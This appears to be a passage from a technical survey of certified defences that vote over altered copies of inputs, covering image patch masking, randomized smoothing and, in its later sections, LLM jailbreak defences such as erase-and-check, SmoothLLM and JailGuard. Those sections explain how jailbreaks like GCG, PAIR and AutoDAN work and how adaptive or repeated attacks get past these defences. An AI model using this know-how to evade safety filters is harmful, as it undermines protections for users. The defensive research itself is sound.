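For ImageNet pictures of 224×224 pixels, Xiang and colleagues normally use 36 masks. Against a patch of 32×32 pixels, or 2% of the picture, their formulas give a stride of 33 pixels and a mask size of 64×64 pixels, so each mask hides 8% of the picture. Using fewer masks requires larger ones, which hide more of the object.

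### Two rounds of masking

The system classifies a picture as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave it in place, add every mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and classify the results.
3. If these labels all agree with the dissenting label, return it. If not, discard it and test the next dissenter.
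4. If no dissenter passes, return the most common label from the first round.

Suppose an attacker puts a 2×2 patch on a 6×6 picture of a horse, in rows 4–5 and columns 2–3. Two of the nine masks hide it completely: the ones that cover columns 1–3 and either rows 3–5 or rows 4–6. The attacker has designed the patch so that six of the other masks lead to "dog" and one to "cat":

| First mask | Number of masks | Label | After adding each second mask | Result |
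|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the patch | 2 | Horse | Always "horse" | Return "horse" |
| Leaves it visible | 1 | Cat | "Horse" when the second mask hides the patch | Discard "cat" |
| Leaves it visible | 6 | Dog | No test, since "dog" is the most common label | |

A majority vote among the nine copies would have returned "dog".

### Why no patch can change the answer

The guarantee holds for every picture that the classifier labels correctly under all pairs of masks when there is no patch. These pairs include each mask paired with itself, which acts as a single mask. Suppose an attacker adds a patch that mask M hides. The attacked and clean pictures differ only inside the patch, so they are identical when M is applied to both.

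- The labels in the first round can't all be wrong, because M leads to the right one. If they all agree, they agree on the right label.
- A dissenter with a wrong label can't pass the second round. One of the second masks is M, which turns the picture into the clean one under two masks. The classifier labels that correctly, and so contradicts the dissenter.
- If the most common label is wrong, then M is a dissenter. With M in place, every second mask produces the clean picture under two masks, so all the labels are right and M passes. The system therefore returns the right label before it reaches step 4.

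Xiang and colleagues certify a test picture if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs to check. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass. Accuracy against any allowed patch can't be lower than this, but it may be higher, because a picture that fails the check isn't necessarily vulnerable.

### Accuracy and computing cost

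Xiang and colleagues' best ImageNet results came from a vision transformer with 84.8% accuracy before they added the defence:

| Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

PatchCleanser hardly reduced clean accuracy. The best earlier certified defence had only 54.6% clean accuracy, and 26.0% certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the picture. These figures were low largely because it required a special network in which each internal signal depends on only a small part of the picture. For larger patches, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was still 46.1% at 64×64 pixels and 20.5% at 112×112 pixels, a quarter of the picture.

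With 36 masks, each picture took 672 milliseconds on one graphics processor. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds and kept 82.7% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Clean pictures usually need only the first round, but an attacker who causes many minority labels can force the system to classify up to 666 copies. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant that compares two masks with different labels. The system applies both masks together and discards any mask whose own label differs from the result. On a certified picture, it never discards a mask that hides the patch, so certified accuracy stays the same. The number of classifications then grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

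An earlier defence, Minority Reports, raises an alarm when the predictions on masked copies of a picture disagree. At one setting, it was certified to detect attacks on 74.3% of the pictures, a larger share than PatchCleanser can be certified to classify correctly. But an attacker can make Minority Reports abstain every time, as with BUZz.

PatchCleanser works much worse when a mask can hide what distinguishes the classes. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German road signs. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7 to 4.8% of the pictures, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because a mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, half the time choosing one mask from near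 the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.5% for a smaller network, with no change to the masks or the proof.

### What the defender has to know

The guarantee requires a local perturbation, with known limits on the size and number of patches. Overestimating the size is fairly safe. When Xiang and colleagues assumed four times the true area, clean accuracy hardly changed and certified accuracy declined gradually. Underestimating the size invalidates the proof, because there may be no mask that covers the whole patch.

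PatchCleanser can allow for more patch shapes or more patches, but this lowers certified accuracy and takes more computation. Six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, including thin strips across its full width. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy against all these rectangles was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% against squares alone. Against two square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Two patches require two masks to hide them and two more for the test, so the classifier must be right under every combination of four masks. A set of 36 masks gives 82,251 such combinations, compared with 666 combinations for one patch.

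The proof fails at its first step if the perturbation covers the whole picture. If an attacker changes every colour value by up to 8 steps, a mask of 64×64 pixels still leaves 92% of the picture perturbed, so no masked copy matches a masked clean picture. All 36 copies may get the same wrong label, which the system then returns in the first round. A mask large enough to hide the whole perturbation would also hide the object.

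### Randomized smoothing

For small changes spread over the whole picture, the best-known certificate obtained by voting is randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that Meng and colleagues compared with ATHENA. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use Gaussian noise and the same network for every copy. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. They prove that no perturbation with an L2 size below

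R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the bell-curve probability used earlier. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64.

The proof relies on overlap. The noisy copies of a picture form a cloud around it, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud. If the move is small compared with σ, most of the copies in the new cloud could just as well have come from the old one, where 90% were "horse". In the worst case, all the copies that aren't "horse" lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. The share of "horse" then falls to

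Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

and no lower. For a perturbation half as large as σ, this is 78%. It reaches one half when ‖δ‖ = 1.28σ, which for σ = 0.5 is again 0.64.

This argument doesn't require the copies to have different weaknesses. They all go through the same kind of filter, and the guarantee comes from how Gaussian clouds overlap. Suppose instead that the classifier answers "horse" after each of ten fixed filters, such as blurring and compression, is applied to a clean picture. After a perturbation, each filter may output a picture that the classifier has never labelled, so the ten earlier answers don't prove what the new ones will be. A proof would need another fact, such as a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. PatchCleanser doesn't rely on different kinds of filter either, since its masks are the same filter in different positions.

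The noise also determines which kind of perturbation the certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the vote shares are all that is known about the classifier, Gaussian noise certifies exactly the perturbations within an L2 distance of R. For any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports that, in its tests, Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise, gave the best trade-off between certified accuracy and radius against L1 perturbations, while Gaussian noise gave the best trade-off against L∞ perturbations.

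These are Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, using the best σ for each radius:

| Certified L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so moving all of them by two thirds of a brightness step gives an L2 change of 1.0, and moving them all by 8 steps gives about 12. Newer versions of the method still have this limitation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes certified L∞ radii as inherently small. Smoothing doesn't replace masks, because turning a black patch of 32×32 pixels white is an L2 change of about 55.

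Since nobody can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Labelling a picture without certifying it took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie.

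### Certified patch defences in 2025 and 2026

Masking remains the leading approach to certified defence against patches. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, still ranks PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for single-label images. Better training has raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet slightly, to 64.9% for a patch covering 2% of the image.

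*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain, to 75.5%, with only one round of masking. Its masks overlap so that k of them, normally six, hide any patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the system returns it. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The paper proves that the masks cover every patch k times, but not that this voting rule always picks the right label. Suppose six masks hide the patch and lead to "horse", while the attacker designs the patch so that exactly six others lead to "dog". Both labels then appear six times, and the rule doesn't specify which to return. The 75.5% is therefore not the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

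PatchCleanser's check uses clean test pictures with known labels. Other work aims to certify pictures that may already contain a patch. For these, one could check whether the unmasked picture's label stays the same under every pair of masks. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check never certifies a picture that was certified when clean and then successfully attacked, because masking the patch restores the right label, which differs from the unmasked picture's label.

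Their method instead looks for one mask after which the label stays the same under any three further masks. This proves that changing one more patch anywhere couldn't alter the system's answer. The clean picture differs from the attacked one by such a change, so both must get the same answer. With patches of 16×16 pixels, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures that had fooled the classifier. *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor to PatchCleanser that lets the designer trade certified accuracy against clean accuracy and speed, certified none of them. The extra masks reduce the share of clean pictures that can be certified. Against a 32-pixel patch, MRCert certified 39.5% of them and PatchCURE 53.4%. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics processor to certify the whole ImageNet validation set, about as long as PatchCleanser takes.

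*CertVLA* (2026) applies masking to models that control robots from camera images. On a real robot, a printed patch lowered one model's success rate from 90% to 40%, and the defence raised it to 60%.

### Certificates for several types of perturbation

A certificate for one type of perturbation usually says little about others, even among the norms. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured this on CIFAR-10. Their proofs calculate limits on the scores that a network could produce under any allowed perturbation, and check that the right class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest. The table shows the share of pictures they could certify, in per cent:

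| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| L∞, then both | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The network in the last row started with L∞ training. Jiang and colleagues then trained it briefly on both norms, with a penalty that keeps its safety margins similar under each. Its accuracy fell 6 points against L∞ changes and rose 26 points against all three norms, but its clean accuracy was only 40.2%.

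If a designer instead required the L∞ and L2 specialists to agree, each would block wrong labels from the attacks it is certified against. But the L2 specialist has no certified resistance to L∞ changes, so an attacker could probably force the system to abstain on most pictures. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses smoothing to look for joint certificates.

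Training on several norms also helped against types of perturbation not used in training. Certified accuracy against 2×2-pixel patches on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% with either single-norm network to as much as 16.0%. PatchCleanser reached 94.3% certified accuracy against a patch covering the same share of the picture. Part of the difference comes from PatchCleanser's much larger, pretrained network, but its proof also has to rule out far fewer perturbations.

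## Language models: voting over rewritten prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot answer a harmful request that it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording, so a defender can send the model several altered copies of each prompt and compare its answers. Here the filters misspell, reword, summarise or translate the text, and the branches usually share one model.

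### What replaces the norm limit

PatchCleanser relies on a limit on the perturbation's area, and randomized smoothing relies on a limit on its norm. Text has no brightness values with which to measure the size of a change. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) also points out that people who write prompts to make a model break its rules have no reason to hide what they changed. The text they add may be longer than the request itself.

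Some researchers instead cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that an attacker may add. Others assume that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. When the attacker rewrites the whole prompt, the only limit left is that the model must still understand the request.

Jailbreaks that depend on a prompt's meaning, such as a fictional setting that makes a harmful request look acceptable, are the hardest for filters to stop. A useful filter keeps the meaning of ordinary prompts, so it usually keeps the meaning of harmful ones too. Rewording may destroy a jailbreak that depends on an odd string of characters, but every faithful rewording preserves one that depends on meaning, so all the branches can fail together. A filter drastic enough to remove the meaning would also leave ordinary users without a proper answer.

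Paraphrasing a prompt can translate an attack into readable language instead of removing it, even when the attack looks like nonsense. The well-known GCG attack adds a string of seemingly random characters to a harmful request. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had the language model Vicuna paraphrase 100 such prompts, and 83 of the paraphrases turned the string into a readable instruction. They then showed people one of the model's responses and two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had led to the response. The participants chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

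### Erasing what the attacker added

Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check is the closest equivalent of PatchCleanser for text. Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The system removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. A safety classifier checks the full prompt and all 20 shortened copies, and the system flags the prompt if the classifier labels any of them harmful. One of these versions is the original request without the attack, so the system is certain to flag the attacked prompt if the classifier recognises the original request as harmful.

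The certified detection rate is therefore the rate at which the classifier detects undisguised harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the classifier, this was 92%, and the system let through 97% of safe prompts. The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Defending against 20 tokens added at the end takes only 21 checks, but if those tokens could be scattered anywhere in a 50-token prompt, the full procedure would need more than 100 trillion. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request instead of adding to it.

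### Random typing errors and a majority vote

SmoothLLM applies the idea of randomized smoothing to prompts. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, describe three steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random.
2. Have the model answer every copy, and use a separate judge to decide whether each answer complies with a harmful request.
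3. If more than half of the answers comply, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the others.

Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character replacements, it succeeded on less than 1% of requests to either model. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, reduced its success rate on Vicuna to 13.9%. The defence was less effective against PAIR, which produces readable jailbreaks. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

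SmoothLLM has a guarantee that depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call an added string k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters differ from the original. Let α be the probability that a randomly altered copy of the prompt has at least k changed characters in that string. Condorcet's formula, with α in place of p and the N copies as voters, then gives the probability that the vote stops the attack. A tie counts as a success for the defence.

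Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that it rarely holds. The success rate of GCG on Llama 2 declined gradually as they replaced more characters, roughly following

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

for k replacements. The curve levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero. They therefore assume only that a copy with at least k changes to the added string still works with probability at most ε.

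One of their examples has a 240-character prompt, 100 characters of which the attacker added. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy, and at least six fall in the added part 97.8% of the time. If ε is 5%, each copy stops the attack with a probability of at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 93%. A vote among ten independent copies would then succeed more than 99.99% of the time.

This figure is reliable only if the estimate of ε is accurate for the particular attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest estimating ε from a success rate averaged over many attack prompts. A 5% average could mean that every jailbreak works on 5% of its copies, in which case voting stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that one jailbreak in twenty works on every copy, in which case the vote fails 5% of the time however many copies it uses. This is the problem of hard inputs that Eckhardt and Lee described for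 software. The new guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG, using an approximation of their defence, and it was no more successful than the static version. This is limited evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks, because poor approximations had made BaRT look much stronger than it was.

Each prompt requires N answers instead of one, and the typing errors make answers to ordinary prompts worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama 2's from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that uses the altered copies for the vote but can return an answer to the original prompt. They report that this variant was about as robust and lost no accuracy on an instruction-following test.

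### Seven ways to reword a prompt

Ji and colleagues replaced the typing errors with seven filters intended to preserve meaning: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The model also does the rewriting, so ten copies take about 20 calls, plus any needed to judge the answers.

Different filters suit different prompts. Correcting the spelling changes much of a GCG string but leaves a fluent jailbreak almost untouched. Summarizing may remove the fictional setting that a fluent jailbreak depends on, but it may also remove details that an ordinary user needs. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to set the probability of using each filter based on the prompt. They rewarded the network both when the language model refused a jailbreak and when it answered an ordinary prompt correctly.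 The training prompts included some from GCG and PAIR but none from AutoDAN, another attack that produces readable text.

The table shows results for Vicuna, with the voting defences using ten copies of each prompt. The attack columns give the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, and the last column gives the share of ordinary prompts whose instructions the model followed.

| Defence | PAIR, static | AutoDAN, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Instructions followed |
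|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, random replacements | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 10% | 2% | 28% | 60% | 22.9% |
| Spelling correction only | 52% | 50% | 68% | 84% | 42.9% |
| Summaries only | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 29.1% |
| Seven filters, equally likely | 44% | 44% | 58% | 68% | 30.7% |
| Seven filters, learned choice | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |

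Mixing the seven filters equally was clearly worse than using the best one alone. In the adaptive tests, PAIR's success rate averaged 57.7% against the seven single filters and was 58% against the mixture. For AutoDAN, the rates were 68.3% and 68%. The average and the mixture also matched to within about a percentage point in three adaptive tests on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Variety among the filters therefore brought no visible benefit over picking one filter at random and using it for all ten copies.

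In both adaptive tests on Vicuna, attacks succeeded 4 percentage points less often with the learned choice than with summaries alone. But each test had only 50 harmful requests, so the difference is two requests. On Llama 2, adaptive PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests with the learned choice and on none with summaries alone.

The learned choice has a much clearer advantage on ordinary prompts, where it kept nearly all of Vicuna's ability to follow instructions. It mostly summarised or reformatted jailbreaks but tended to correct the spelling or change the tense of ordinary prompts, so it works more like a selector than a vote among filters with different weaknesses. It also handled AutoDAN well, which it wasn't trained on, though this may just mean that summarising works well against most readable jailbreaks.

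Erase-and-check did very well against static AutoDAN prompts, but the adaptive attack succeeded on 60% of the requests. Readable jailbreaks like these can change the request itself, and the proof behind the certificate doesn't cover such changes. Ji and colleagues used the protected model as the safety classifier, and its many false alarms account for much of the loss on ordinary prompts.

### An alarm when the answers differ

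*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) runs a model on altered copies of a text or image input and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of attack. A jailbreak may work on some copies and meet a refusal on others, while an ordinary question should get much the same answer each time. Feature squeezing also uses disagreement to detect attacks on images, as Rajaratnam and colleagues' system does for speech. JailGuard also covers hijacking, in which text inside a document or message diverts a model from its user's task.

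The system makes eight altered copies and represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers. It then calculates how similar every pair of answers is. Let Qᵢ(k) be the similarity between answers i and k, divided by the sum of answer i's similarities to all the answers, including itself. JailGuard compares answers i and j using

D(i, j) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k))

and flags a text prompt if any pair scores at least 0.02.

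Suppose there are only three copies, and the model complies with two and refuses the third. The two compliant answers have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the refusal. For the first compliant answer, the three values of Q are about 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20. For the refusal, they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. D is 0.001 between the two compliant answers but 0.19 between the first compliant answer and the refusal, so the system raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if the model refuses every copy. But if the jailbreak works on every copy, the answers are similar and the prompt can pass.

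Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on GPT-3.5 with 4,000 attack prompts of 12 types and 6,000 ordinary prompts. They chose a mixture of three text filters. One adds punctuation, one translates the prompt into another language and back, and one inserts characters, mostly in sentences full of frequently repeated words. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

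| Method | Attacks flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, random replacements | 45.0% | 6.1% | 74.3% |
| Best single filter (targeted insertion) | 79.2% | 11.6% | 84.7% |
| Random mixture of all the text filters | 83.5% | 18.5% | 82.3% |
| Tuned mixture of three filters | 86.1% | 13.8% | 86.1% |

The tuned mixture beat the best single filter by only 1.4 points of accuracy, and the random mixture did worse than that filter. The gain may be partly due to tuning, because Zhang and colleagues chose the filters, their probabilities and the threshold using 70% of the dataset, then reported results for all of it. For images, a tuned mixture of rotation, blurring and colour reduction reached 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the best single filter, random conversion to greyscale.

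Most of the tuned mixture's mistakes were on prompts that JailGuard would have classified correctly using just one of the three filters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that always choosing the right filter would raise text accuracy to 95.9%, but JailGuard has no way to identify that filter for a given prompt.

More copies don't always improve accuracy. In a smaller test, increasing the number from 2 to 32 raised the share of text attacks that the mixture flagged from 66% to 100%. But for most filters, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies, because each added answer is another chance for an ordinary prompt to be flagged for producing one that differs from the rest. Requests without a single correct answer, such as suggesting names for a chat group, also cause false alarms because their answers vary.

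Checking a prompt with eight copies used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens and cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5's prices. If the system processes the copies together, the check adds one or two seconds. False alarms are a bigger obstacle, because if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be genuine.

Zhang and colleagues' adaptive test used 200 attack prompts and lowered the detection rates of individual filters by 1.5 to 6 points. The prompts were meant to mislead two of the filters but didn't target the comparison of answers, so the test didn't cover the whole system. They also warn that JailGuard may fail on attacks outside their dataset.

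### Unseen attacks and repeated attempts

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared JailGuard with other detectors on three models that accept pictures and text, in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. They used five attacks, most of which were outside JailGuard's original dataset. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe prompt; guessing scores 0.5. JailGuard averaged 0.73, 0.53 and 0.74 on the three models. Against one attack it scored 0.27, so it usually rated the attack prompts as less suspicious than safe ones. This could happen if the model's answers agree across all copies of an attack prompt, and changing the alarm threshold wouldn't fix it.

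Liang and colleagues' own detector uses the model's internal signals instead of comparing answers. They trained it on safe and harmful requests without any jailbreaks, and it averaged 0.9999 on all three models. This is strong evidence that a detector can work on unfamiliar attacks without altering the prompt. But all five attacks came from earlier work, and none was designed to evade the new detector. Carlini and Wagner bypassed image detectors based on internal signals by designing attacks specifically for those detectors.

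*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared fixed prompts with an attacker who had up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. It tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On fixed prompts, paraphrasing each prompt once lowered the attack success rate from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen, a drop well within sampling error, and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama.

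Their strongest defence adds safety instructions around the prompt and has the model check its own answer before releasing it. On Qwen, fixed prompts succeeded against it 9.7% of the time, but the persistent attacker succeeded on 45.0% of requests. Most of this increase came from the extra attempts rather than from what the attacker learned, since an attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled requests. The defence also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

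Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test voting among altered copies, but repeated attempts would be a problem there too. SmoothLLM adds new random typing errors to the copies each time, so an attacker can resubmit the same prompt and might succeed on a later try, as with random image filters.
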